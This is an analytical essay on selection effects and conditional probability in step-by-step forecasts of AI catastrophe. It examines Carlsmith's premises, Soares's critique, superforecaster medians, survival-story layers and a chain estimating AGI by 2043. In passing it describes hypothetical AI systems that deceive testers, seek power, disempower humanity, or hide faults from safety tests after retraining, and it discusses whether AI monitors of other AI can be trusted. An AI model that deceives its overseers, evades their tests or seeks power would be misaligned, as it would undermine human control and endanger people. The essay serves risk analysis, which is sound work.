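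Learning that somebody built a technology despite obstacles can change a forecast. We started with a 50% probability that AI developers were racing, and learning that they built the AI raises it to 70%. If the AI was hard to build, they were probably racing, because without a race they would have had only a 10% chance of building it. If it was easy, they had less need of a race, but the probability of racing falls only to 64%, which is still above the initial 50%.

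The later steps of a chain take place only in worlds where developers succeeded, so the 64% and the 83% are the right figures for those steps. These figures don't apply to worlds in general. Griffith and colleagues likewise warn that, in medical data, a correlation produced by selection may not hold outside the sample.

The pattern is similar in the 500 worlds where developers fail. Developers race in 17% of the easy ones (25 of 150) and 36% of the hard ones (125 of 350). Racing goes with hard technology in both groups, even though the two are unrelated overall, because the worlds where developers succeed have more racing and more easy technology than the worlds where they fail. When the groups are combined, this difference links racing to easy technology, which exactly cancels the link to hard technology inside each group.

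Each estimate in a chain is conditional on an earlier step having definitely happened. Weaker evidence that the step happened creates a weaker correlation between its causes. Suppose we have only a rumour of success, which would circulate in 80% of the worlds where developers succeed and 20% of those where they fail. Given the rumour, the probability of racing is 60% if the technology is easy and 66% if it is hard.

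### When the correlation is negative, zero or positive

Conditioning on a joint effect can create a correlation between its causes. The way the causes combine determines whether a correlation appears and whether it is positive or negative.

Among the worlds where developers succeed, the odds of racing are 225 to 125 in the easy ones and 125 to 25 in the hard ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.36. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no correlation, and a ratio below 1 means racing is less common when the technology is easy.

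To see where the 0.36 comes from, let p be the probability that the technology is easy and q the probability that developers race. Write P11 for the chance of success when both are true, P10 when the technology is easy but nobody races, P01 when it is hard and developers race, and P00 when neither is true. The four kinds of successful world then have these shares of all worlds:

- easy and racing: p × q × P11
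- easy, no racing: p × (1 − q) × P10
- hard and racing: (1 − p) × q × P01
- hard, no racing: (1 − p) × (1 − q) × P00

The odds ratio is the first share times the last, divided by the product of the middle two. Everything involving p and q cancels, which leaves

odds ratio = (P11 × P00) / (P10 × P01) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36

Changing only the chance of success when exactly one cause is present gives all three possible results:

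| Chance of success with both, one or neither | Odds ratio | Racing if easy | Racing if hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.36 | 64% | 83% |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.25 | 82% | 67% |

In the second row, each cause triples the chance of success, and the two together multiply it by nine. When effects multiply exactly like this, conditioning on success leaves the causes independent. In the third row, each cause alone only doubles the chance, but together they still multiply it by nine. Those numbers might be right if a race raises plenty of money but money achieves little when the technology is hard. Developers who succeed then probably had both advantages, so learning that a developer had one makes the other more likely.

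If each cause instead adds a fixed amount to the chance of success, the correlation is always negative. If the starting chance is a and the two causes add b and c, the top of the fraction is a × (a + b + c) and the bottom is (a + b) × (a + c), which is larger by b × c. The original model is an example, since each cause adds 0.4.

Two causes can reinforce each other and still become negatively correlated. In the hospital example, 8% of the people with both diseases would be in the sample if the effects of the two diseases added, and 33% if they multiplied. The actual figure is 10.2%, so the diseases reinforce each other, but not enough to prevent a negative correlation. In another of Berkson's examples, the sample contains 0.41% of people with neither disease, 0.45% of those with only cholecystitis, 0.56% of those with only diabetes and 0.93% of those with both. Multiplying would give only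 about 0.62% for the last group, so the correlation is positive, and cholecystitis is more common among the diabetic patients (4.9%) than among the others (3.3%).

Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, note that the rates Berkson chose produced a positive correlation. In real hospitals, the correlation could be positive or negative. *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* (1986) points out that a doctor may respond to a combination of conditions differently than the separate admission rates would suggest.

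The rule also applies to the app data on blood pressure drugs. Griffith's team suggested that people taking the drugs might be keener to use the app, and that people with symptoms might be more likely to remember to enter their data. If each simply added to the chance of taking part, selection would produce a negative correlation between the drugs and Covid-19, but the app data showed a positive one. Selection could produce a positive correlation only if the two factors together multiplied the chance of taking part by more than the product of their separate effects, or if one of them made people less likely to take part. The team acknowledged that the direction of the bias was hard to judge, since people with severe symptoms might be too ill to use the app.

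The usual summary is still partly true. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if two independent causes both make an event more likely, they must be negatively correlated either when it happens or when it doesn't. In the second row of the table, racing and ease are unrelated when developers succeed but negatively correlated when they fail, with an odds ratio of (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.7), or 0.18.

An odds ratio far from 1 can correspond to a small difference in probability. If developers race in 90% of worlds instead of half, the odds ratio in the original model is still 0.36. But given success, the probability of racing is 94% if the technology is easy and 98% if it is hard. A forecaster who is already nearly sure that developers will race would learn little more about racing from knowing how hard the technology was.

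### From racing to careless deployment

A forecaster may care about racing mainly because of its consequences. Suppose developers deploy their AI carelessly 80% of the time if they race and 20% of the time if they don't, and the difficulty of the technology doesn't affect these rates. Before anyone assumes success, careless deployment is equally likely whether the technology is easy or hard.

Among the 150 hard worlds where developers succeed, they deploy carelessly in 100 of the 125 with racing and 5 of the 25 without it, or 70% overall. Among the 350 easy worlds where they succeed, they deploy carelessly in 180 of the 225 with racing and 25 of the 125 without it, or 59%. Difficulty now predicts carelessness, although making the technology harder would not make any developer more careless. As in the HIV study, the correlation arises because of another factor that affects the outcome, in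 this case racing.

Suppose a chain has three steps: developers build the AI, the technology turns out to have been hard, and the developers deploy the AI carelessly. The correct product is 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.70, or 10.5%. A forecaster might remember that success makes racing more common but forget that hard technology makes it more common still. They would then use 62% for the last step, which is the share of all 500 successful worlds with careless deployment, and get 9.3%. The error is fairly small, and uncertainty about the 80% and 20% could easily matter more.

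The model also assumes that ease and racing start out independent, which is doubtful, since companies may rush into a field because progress there looks easy. In Jiang and Ding's formula, which covers this case, the odds ratio after selection is the original odds ratio multiplied by (P11 × P00) / (P10 × P01). Suppose developers race in two-thirds of easy worlds and one-third of hard ones, for an original odds ratio of 4. After selection it is 4 × 0.36, or 1.44. Among worlds where developers succeed, they race in 78% of the easy ones and 71% of the hard ones, and careless deployment is slightly more common in the easy worlds, at 67% against 63%. Selection has narrowed the original gap in racing without reversing it. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how strongly easy progress attracts competitors before concluding that AI built against the odds will probably be deployed carelessly.

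## Worlds where powerful agentic AI is built despite obstacles

Each of Carlsmith's premises changes the mix of worlds left from the original 1,000, which can raise or lower the probability of the next premise. For most of the premises, there are reasons to expect either effect.

### From affordable systems to hard alignment

Assuming the first premise, that APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070, removes the 350 worlds where AI progress was too slow. In the remaining worlds people have probably found many uses for AI, so strong incentives to build APS systems are more likely. But fast progress may also have produced excellent AI of other kinds. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that the incentives would be weak, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work without any of them planning strategically. He gave strong incentives an 80% chance because he expected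 planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many tasks.

In his sense of the word, there can be an incentive to make a dangerous product even if nobody wants it to be dangerous. If people will buy tables and a carpenter can only make flammable ones, the carpenter has an incentive to make flammable tables, even though every customer would prefer a fireproof one.

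The first premise also affects alignment. Worlds where APS systems arrive by 2070 have had less time for safety research than worlds where they arrive later. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said he would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across the board) came after 2070. But anyone able to build an APS system must know a lot about how AI works, and some of that knowledge should help to control it. Carlsmith thought that by then it might not be very hard to remove many of a system's power-seeking tendencies.

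Strong incentives exist in 520 of the 1,000 worlds. As explained earlier, they raise the probability of the alignment premise from an implied 15% to 40%. But developers also have a lot to lose, and Carlsmith expected regulation, lawsuits, public anger and fear for their own safety to make people reluctant to deploy systems they had doubts about. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many faults.

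He was worried because developers using current methods search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. He thought a system might also deceive its testers, but only under fairly specific conditions. It would have to care whether people deployed it, gain enough from deployment, and escape detection.

### From hard alignment to catastrophe

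In the 208 worlds that pass the first three premises, people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to do so, and find attractive but flawed ones much easier to build than safe ones. The fourth premise is that deployed systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith wrote that assuming premises 2 and 3 raises the probability of such failures "a lot", to 65%.

Carlsmith gave no starting figure, but we can make a rough estimate. APS systems are feasible in 650 worlds, and premise 2 or 3 is false in 442 of these. If trillion-dollar failures still happen in 5% of the 442, that adds 22 worlds to the 135 in his chain, and the probability across all 650 is 24%. Assuming premises 2 and 3 raises the probability from 24% to 65%. The 5% is a guess, but doubling it would raise the 24% only to 28%.

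Much of this rise is causal, since systems that are prone to seek power do more damage when people deploy them. Selection probably also contributes, because worlds with strong incentives are likely to have many developers, and Carlsmith expected the less responsible ones to deploy risky systems first and pressure the others to follow.

Hard alignment could also make people more careful. The third premise includes worlds where developers know that their systems are hard to align, and those developers may hold back. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance of avoiding the damage, mainly for three reasons. He expected smaller failures to come first, so premise 4 requires people to have responded badly to them. Some misaligned systems might have limited abilities or only short-term goals. And everyone involved would have strong incentives to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

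Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that misalignment has to be severe before it supports this step. A system that cared slightly too much about humans drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To disempower humanity, a system would have to care so little about the consequences that it accepted them in order to gain power. Carlsmith's third premise covers only misaligned systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but it doesn't specify how much power they would seek. If the systems in most of the 208 worlds would seek only a little, Carlsmith's 65% is too high.

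Thorstad doubts that severe misalignment is likely, partly because language models understand moral objections well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. His test is weak evidence, because a system that can explain why people object to a plan might still carry it out.

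In the 135 worlds that pass the fourth premise, whatever precautions people took have already failed to prevent enormous damage. Carlsmith thought things would look "dire" in such a world. But he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far short of humanity losing all its power. Damage on this scale could also provoke product recalls, new laws or international bans. He settled on a 40% probability of disempowerment in these worlds.

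Soares gave 95%, doubting that many AI systems would be capable enough to cause a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone. If he is right, most worlds that satisfy the fourth premise also satisfy the fifth. Carlsmith was sympathetic and replied that he had been thinking about revising his figure to reflect a stronger correlation between the two. For this change alone to explain his later total of more than 10%, the figure would have had to rise from 40% to at least 78%.

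The last premise is that losing power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave this 95% but said he had not thought about it much. The AI systems in the remaining 54 worlds have objectives that nobody intended and have taken power by force, deception or other means people didn't agree to, so it would be surprising if they created a good future. It is still possible, and he mentions that the systems might be conscious and live well, or share some human values.

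### What the superforecasters thought

Carlsmith later had superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, assess his premises. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, organised this and had them work alone at first and then question each other's forecasts. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians of their final answers, which are shown below beside Carlsmith's own figures and those of Soares, who chose his quickly and to the nearest 5%.

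| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

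The superforecasters put the chance that the first three premises are all true at 42%, about twice Carlsmith's 21%, but they thought catastrophe was much less likely to follow. If all three are true, Carlsmith's figures imply a 25% chance of existential catastrophe, Soares's imply 90%, and the superforecasters' imply 0.5%.

When the superforecasters gave a single probability for all six premises being true, the median was 1%, five times the product in the table. They may have failed to condition fully on the earlier premises. But multiplying medians can also cause a gap like this, even when every forecaster conditions correctly. Suppose three forecasters consider two premises. One gives 20% and 90%, another gives 90% and 20%, and the last gives 20% for both. Their products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median product is 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those gives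 4%.

Good Judgment's survey explained the multiple-stage fallacy and asked forecasters whether the product of their step-by-step probabilities differed much from the probability they would have given directly. A forecaster who noticed a difference would then have to decide which number to trust.

The superforecasters may have updated enough on the earlier premises when they gave the fifth premise 5%, even though that looks low for a world in which misaligned AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage. Their medians imply that humanity loses power in this way in about 0.5% of all worlds, so their estimate is ten times higher when they assume the damage. They may have thought that people would contain most failures of this size.

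Carlsmith lowered his own estimate of the risk only slightly in response. The written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a track record. He also regarded the last premise as largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill may not help.

He is also subject to a selection effect. In his original report, he wrote that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected for being concerned" about it. Someone who mostly hears from worried people may overestimate the probability of every premise, even if they condition correctly.

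### Soares's charge that the chain understates the risk

For the three-premise version of the chain in Carlsmith's appendix, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith had given 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Some of this gap comes from different definitions. Soares said he was thinking of his own category of "scary" systems instead of APS systems.

Soares shared Yudkowsky's complaint that people prefer middling probabilities. Whatever the subject, six steps at 50% each multiply to about 1.6%, and three multiply to 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% estimate lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the step-by-step format.

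If the multi-premise format were lowering Carlsmith's estimate, cutting the premises from six to three should have raised it, but it stayed at about 5%. This is weak evidence in his favour, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent and admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

Soares predicted that splitting the argument into more steps would lower the total, and his own total still fell, from 77% with three premises to 69% with six. He also gave the alignment premise 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one. The long version also assumes strong incentives, but he thought these were certain, so the assumption should not have changed his answer. He was rounding to the nearest 5%, so the drop may be only a rounding error.

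Soares thought that if the first one or two surprising premises came true, some underlying force was probably driving the whole series, so the later probabilities should be much closer to 100%. A forecaster's general doubt about the argument should fade as well. Carlsmith, for example, felt that his scenario was a very specific way for things to go, and that such visions are usually wrong. But anyone estimating the fifth premise is assuming that four specific predictions have already come true, and in that case the scenario deserves more trust.

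Carlsmith agreed with this but defended breaking arguments into steps. Some predictions do require several separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. If a common factor links the steps, he thought that factor should be a separate premise. For example, a forecaster in 2015 could have estimated how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner, then allowed for the chance that he would win the nomination even if he wasn't.

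Soares also pointed out that people can reverse the method by listing what humanity needs to survive. His example required at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. These were not his own estimates, but they seem as modest as Carlsmith's and imply a much higher risk.

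Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. For instance, a research community that isn't very competent could still solve an easy version of the problem. How much this matters depends on how often people survive in the other 77.5% of worlds. If they survive in 40% of those, the overall chance of survival is 53.5%, more than double the product of 22.5%.

### Are difficulty, timing and society's response unrelated?

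Carlsmith suggested that the correlation Soares had in mind might come from a sudden jump in AI capabilities, general incompetence in society, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he thought that the ease of alignment seemed "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense" with when advanced AI arrives and how well society responds. The difficulty of alignment is a fact about a technology, while the response depends on governments, companies and the public. He concluded that the best candidates for a link were epistemic, meaning they come from our uncertainty about whose views to trust.

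We can use the forecasts in the table to see how strong an epistemic link would be. A reader might initially give Soares a 10% chance of being right and Carlsmith 90%. Soares gave the first four premises a joint probability of 73%, and Carlsmith gave them 13.5%. If all four come true, the probability that Soares is right rises to 37%. The reader's estimate for the fifth premise should then be 61%, rather than the 45.5% implied by their original trust in each.

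The same reasoning does little to settle the dispute between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. The superforecasters' medians give the first four premises a joint probability of 10%, so if all four came true, including a trillion dollars of damage, the odds would shift towards Carlsmith by a factor of only 1.3. The two sides disagree much more about the next premise, to which Carlsmith gives 40% and the superforecasters 5%.

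Two unrelated factors can make the premises correlated even without an epistemic link, because each factor may affect several premises. Harder alignment and a worse response from society both make the damage in the fourth premise more likely. The table below covers 400 hypothetical worlds where the first three premises are true. Alignment is either moderately or extremely hard, society responds either well or badly, and all four combinations are equally common. The probabilities of damage are invented, but they average to Carlsmith's 65%.

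| Alignment and response | Worlds | Chance of the damage | Worlds with the damage | Chance of disempowerment after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely hard, poor | 100 | 90% | 90 | 70% |
| Extremely hard, good | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30% |
| Moderately hard, poor | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30% |
| Moderately hard, good | 100 | 30% | 30 | 10% |

Alignment difficulty and a bad response from society are unrelated before we assume the damage, but negatively correlated afterwards. Among the 260 damaged worlds, society responded badly in 70% of those where alignment was only moderately hard, compared with 56% of those where it was extremely hard.

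This correlation hardly affects the risk. The correct probability of disempowerment in the 260 worlds is 41.5%. A forecaster who knew that extreme difficulty and poor responses had both become more common (62% each), but treated them as independent, would get 42.2%. A forecaster who ignored both increases would get 35%. So even if Carlsmith is right that the two factors are unrelated, a trillion dollars of damage is evidence of both extreme difficulty and poor responses, and should raise the probability of the fifth premise.

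Carlsmith's reasons for his numbers suggest that he partly accounted for this selection effect. He noted that the fourth premise requires people to have responded inadequately to earlier failures, and he thought a world where that premise came true would be in serious trouble. The disagreement is over whether his 40% estimate is high enough to account for the effect.

Timing can become linked to difficulty one step earlier. The alignment premise, that alignment is much harder than building an attractive flawed system, is more likely to be true if the problem is intrinsically hard or if researchers have had little time to work on it. If either can be enough to make the premise true, then assuming it is true makes intrinsic difficulty and lack of time negatively correlated. For example, if researchers had decades to prepare and the premise is still true, the problem is probably very difficult.

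Some of the links may also be causal. Carlsmith writes that if AI capabilities increase very quickly, people have less time to learn from failures and correct them. A sudden jump would therefore directly weaken society's response, in addition to any selection effect.

### When the obstacle is a safety test

Getting past an obstacle can also make a later disaster less likely. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI systems, 100 (10%) are unsafe. Developers deploy only the systems that pass a safety test, which 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones do. They therefore deploy 855 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones, so only 2.3% of the deployed systems are unsafe.

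But all 20 have faults that the test misses. Developers learn nothing new about these systems by repeating the test if it misses the same faults again. A different test that caught 80% of the remaining unsafe systems, and again passed 95% of safe ones, would cut the unsafe share to about 0.5%. Multiplying the pass rates of two tests is therefore a mistake unless the tests miss different faults.

The faults the test misses may also be harder to deal with later. Suppose every unsafe system eventually fails, and operators can contain 90% of the failures caused by faults the test catches but only 50% of those caused by faults it misses. With no test, 18 of the 1,000 systems (1.8%) would cause an uncontained failure. With the test, 10 of the 875 deployed systems (1.1%) would. The test still helps, but much less than the fall in the share of unsafe systems from 10% to 2.3% suggests. A forecaster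 who applied the pre-test average containment rate of 82% to the 2.3% would expect only 0.4% of deployed systems to cause an uncontained failure.

Soares expected developers to make this problem worse. He imagined an AI system drawing up plans to kill everyone, and developers retraining it until it no longer appeared to do so. Retraining might remove only the signs their tests could detect. In the example, if retraining only hid the faults of 20 of the 80 unsafe systems that failed, the number of unsafe systems in use would double to 40. Carlsmith thought developers who saw such a blatant plan would react much more strongly, though he was less sure about subtler signs.

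Testing systems before deployment lowers the probability of the fourth premise in Carlsmith's chain. If that premise comes true anyway, the systems that did the damage had probably passed some tests. A forecaster estimating the fifth premise should therefore picture faults that people have already failed to detect at least once.

### AI survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the question from the other end. They ask what could save humanity if AI would otherwise destroy it, and they consider four answers, which they call survival stories:

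- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI doesn't destroy humanity because its goals prevent it from doing so.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat these as layers of protection, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. Their estimate covers the next few thousand years and counts near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy as destruction. As Grossi (2025) explains in *What are the odds?*, they estimate each layer's chance of failing assuming the earlier layers have failed. They then multiply these chances, as in Carlsmith's chain. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that AI destroys humanity is 6.25%.

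They also write that the challenges facing each story are "structurally independent" of the challenges facing the others. The chain rule doesn't require independence. Scientific barriers and political bans can fail for unrelated reasons, and oversight may still be less likely to work in the worlds where both fail.

Grossi objects that oversight depends on alignment. People will probably need AI to monitor extremely powerful AI, and if alignment has failed, they can't trust the AI doing the monitoring. He therefore lowers oversight's chance of success from 50% to 25%, which raises the probability of destruction to 9.4%. A similar argument about the link between oversight and a ban raises it further, to 10.4%.

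The direction is plausible, but the figures are unreliable. Grossi assumes that oversight by AI works whenever alignment succeeds. Alignment has a 50% chance of success in the worlds that reach it, so oversight by AI must have at least a 50% chance there too, but his calculation gives it 25%. The probability of destruction depends on how often people could control hostile AI without trustworthy AI to help them. If they could do so 10% of the time, the probability of destruction is 11.25%.

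The risk may also depend on why a ban didn't prevent powerful AI. Governments may have tried to ban the research and failed to agree, which is a bad sign for oversight, or nobody may have wanted a ban because AI systems were behaving well, which is a good sign for alignment. Grossi describes a worse case, in which a ban cuts off funding for research and AI becomes powerful anyway by improving itself. People would then have outdated methods for controlling it.

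In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc leaves most of this aside and disputes the case against the alignment story. He says that nation-states also have long-term goals and come into conflict with people, but we don't conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. He also argues that power can be useful to an AI system without being worth every sacrifice, just as a father needs some resources to look after his children but doesn't need to keep acquiring more. He mentions the claim about structural independence only when considering what would count as a serious challenge to a survival story, and doesn't base an objection on it.

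Cappelen and colleagues replied that humans may be unable to deter AI vastly more powerful than they are, and that over thousands of years nation-states do pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe. This reply defends their pessimism about alignment but doesn't address how the layers depend on one another.

Dependence between the steps matters even if Svarc is right. Raising alignment's chance of success from 50% to 80% would cut the probability of destruction from 6.25% to 2.5%, provided that oversight still has a 50% chance of working. But if alignment usually succeeds, the worlds where it fails are more unusual, and may have exceptionally careless developers or deceptive AI. If oversight works in only 25% of those worlds, the probability of destruction is 3.75%.

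Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* points out that the four stories may leave out some ways to survive. For example, many superhuman AI systems might coexist and keep growing more powerful without destroying humanity. Leaving out such futures makes the estimated risk too high, whereas Carlsmith's total is too low if it leaves out routes to disaster. Under-updating is a separate error that makes both kinds of estimate too low when the same conditions weaken several protections at once.

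## How deadlines and the order of steps select worlds

Most forecasts of AI risk have a deadline. Carlsmith's is 2070, and all six of his premises have to come true by then. If several things have to happen one after another before a deadline, the worlds where they all do are mostly ones where each happened unusually fast.

### Two hard steps and a deadline

Suppose AI developers need two breakthroughs, one after the other, within 20 years. Each year of work on a breakthrough has the same chance of producing it, and the two waits are independent. On average, the first takes 100 years and the second takes 1,000. Both arrive in time in about one world in 540.

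In those worlds, the first breakthrough takes 6.5 years on average. The second takes 6.8, only a few months longer, even though it is ten times as hard. That leaves an average of 6.8 years left over.

This happens because a breakthrough with an average wait of 1,000 years is almost as likely to arrive in the twentieth year as in the first, and the same is roughly true of one with an average wait of 100 years. If both arrive within T years, every way of dividing that period into the first wait, the second wait and the time left over is therefore about equally likely, so each of the three averages about T/3. Making a step harder reduces the number of worlds that pass it, but barely changes how long it takes in the worlds that do.

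Conditioning on meeting the deadline also makes the two waits correlated, even though they were unrelated before, because whether the deadline is met depends on both. If the first wait takes t years, the second must end within the remaining T − t years, and on average it takes half of that time. Each extra year spent on the first step therefore shortens the expected second wait by six months. Since both waits have the same variance, this slope of −1/2 is also their correlation.

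The physicist Brandon Carter developed this model in 1983 to study how intelligent life evolved, and Watson (2008) extended it. *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018) explains that with n hard steps, the average gap between them is T/(n + 1). Life on Earth began about four billion years ago, and complex life may have another billion years left. That would fit Watson's best guess of four hard steps of about a billion years each.

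Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998) illustrates the result with a burglar's problem. You have an hour to open five combination locks by trial and error, and on average they take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. In the rare cases where you open all five, the first two take about 35 seconds and 4.5 minutes, close to their usual times. The third takes 12 minutes, the fourth and fifth take about 14 minutes each, and about 14 minutes are left at the end.

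Someone who saw only the successful hours could not tell which of the last two locks was harder. Hanson's *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) applies this to biology. Life's early appearance on Earth doesn't show that life starts easily, because intelligent observers can arise only on planets where the hard steps happened quickly. Likewise, if powerful AI arrives by 2043, how quickly each breakthrough came will be poor evidence of how hard it was.

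The model needs care when applied to AI because some steps, such as building a power station, have a minimum length. The hard steps then divide only the time that remains. Investment may also make a step more likely with each passing year, in which case the step tends to happen later in the period than the model predicts.

The first example also assumes that a forecaster knows how hard the steps are. If the forecaster doesn't, learning that a deadline was met also changes the probability of each type of world. Suppose half of all worlds are fast, with an average wait of 20 years for each breakthrough, and half are slow, with an average wait of 200. Two breakthroughs arrive within 20 years in 26% of fast worlds and 0.5% of slow ones, so 98% of the worlds that meet the deadline are fast. The chance that a third breakthrough takes less than ten years is 22% across all worlds, but 39% in those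 that met the deadline. If all worlds had the same average wait, the ones that met the deadline would just have been lucky, and a forecaster would have no reason to expect the third breakthrough sooner.

### A chain with a deadline of 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is a step-by-step estimate with a tight deadline. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had done well in forecasting competitions. They entered the essay in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and about 45%.

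To count as transformative AGI, AI has to do nearly all valuable work for about $25 an hour or less, which the essay takes as the cost of a human worker, and people have to be using it on a large scale by 2043. AI as intelligent as a person but too expensive to replace most workers wouldn't count.

These are the ten steps, with the number of worlds that remain out of 100,000:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps | Worlds left out of 100,000 |
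|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60,000 |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24,000 |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3,840 |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2,304 |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1,060 |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% | 742 |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 668 |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 467 |
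| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 421 |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 400 |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 0.4% for a deadline of 2043. With a deadline of 2100, the same framework gives 41%, about a hundred times as much. The probability of low running costs rises from 16% to 75%, and that of enough chips and power from 46% to 99%. The second step is no longer needed, because people take 20 to 30 years to learn skilled work by practising one thing after another, and AI that learned at that pace could be ready by 2100 but not by 2043.

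Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if transformative AGI arrived by 2043, it would probably be in the last five years, the final quarter of the period. The hard-steps model gives a rough check. If n hard steps in a row are all completed by the deadline, the chance that the last one finishes in the final quarter is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is 44% for two steps and 58% for three. Their expectation makes sense if at least three of the steps are hard and have to happen in sequence.

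It also explains why they worried so much about delays. With three hard steps, a five-year interruption before the last step was complete would push 58% of the otherwise successful worlds past the deadline. They gave a severe war a 75% chance of making an otherwise successful world miss the deadline, which corresponds to a delay of just over seven years in the same model.

### Which of their adjustments are causal

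Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and cited Silver's forecast about Trump as an example. They said their probabilities were properly conditional, and listed the ways a world on track for transformative AGI would differ from the average one.

Most of their adjustments to the later steps are causal. They thought AGI would make regulation more likely, because people would fear for their jobs and governments would fear for national security. They thought it would also make war more likely, because a country whose exports and armed forces were about to become obsolete might attack while it still could. They also thought AI would help people engineer dangerous pathogens, but also develop treatments for natural ones.

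Their adjustments for chips and power depend more on selection. They expected that in worlds on track for transformative AGI, chips would be unusually cheap and efficient, and people would build factories and power stations far faster than they did in 2023. This link could exist even if AGI caused none of these conditions, because a world without cheap chips is much less likely to stay on track. But some of the link is probably causal, because investors who see that AGI is close will pay for more factories.

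The causal adjustment for war is small. Without considering AGI, they leaned towards a chance of about 30% that China would attack Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made, and about 10% for a global war. The chance of at least one is between 30% and 40%, depending on how much the two overlap. Their figure for a severe war after allowing for AGI was 40%, so the adjustment added at most ten percentage points. Replacing that 40% with 30% would raise the final result only from 0.40% to 0.44%.

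The production step may be missing a larger adjustment. It gives equal weight to seven levels of need, from under 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) to over a billion, each with a matching need for electricity. The chance of meeting the need falls from 98% at the lowest level to under 1% at the two highest, and the average is 46%.

But by this point in the chain, the only worlds left are those where AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run, and AGI that cheap probably doesn't need enormous numbers of chips. If this ruled out the three highest of the seven levels, the average over the other four would be 79% and the final result would be 0.69%. Giving all seven levels equal weight is right only if those weights already take the low running cost into account.

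### Does the order matter?

In a footnote, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that some of the steps might make more sense in a different order. For example, they could have asked how likely chip production is to grow if nothing derails it, instead of how likely a derailment is if production has grown.

The chain rule works in any order, because P(A) × P(B|A) and P(B) × P(A|B) both equal the probability that A and B happen. But the individual probabilities depend on the order. In their table, the war step comes after the massive growth in production, and a war over Taiwan would probably have prevented that growth. The growth is therefore evidence that no such war has happened. This selection effect lowers the probability of war, while the causal effect of AGI raises it.

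To see how much the order of steps could matter, suppose that 1,000 worlds have passed the first four steps and that a derailing war would happen in 300 of them. The 46% estimate for production could mean two things.

The 46% might be the probability that production grows in worlds without a war. Of 1,000 worlds, 700 are then peaceful, and production grows in 322 of those. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get the same result by multiplying 46% by 70%, so on this reading their answer is right even though the labels are reversed.

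Or the 46% might cover all 1,000 worlds, including those with a war. Suppose production still grows in 10% of the worlds with a war, which is 30 worlds. Then 430 of the 460 worlds where it grows are peaceful, so the probability for the war step should be 93% instead of 70%. The final result would rise to 0.53%.

The first reading fits the essay better. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based the 46% on how quickly manufacturers could expand, and they gave a 98% chance of meeting the lowest levels of need. That 98% is too high to include much chance of a war that stops production.

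Even if they did count war twice, correcting it would make little difference. Raising the probabilities for war, pandemics and depressions to 95% each moves the result from 0.40% to 0.57%, and raising them to 100% gives 0.67%. These probabilities were already fairly high, so no selection effect could raise them much further.

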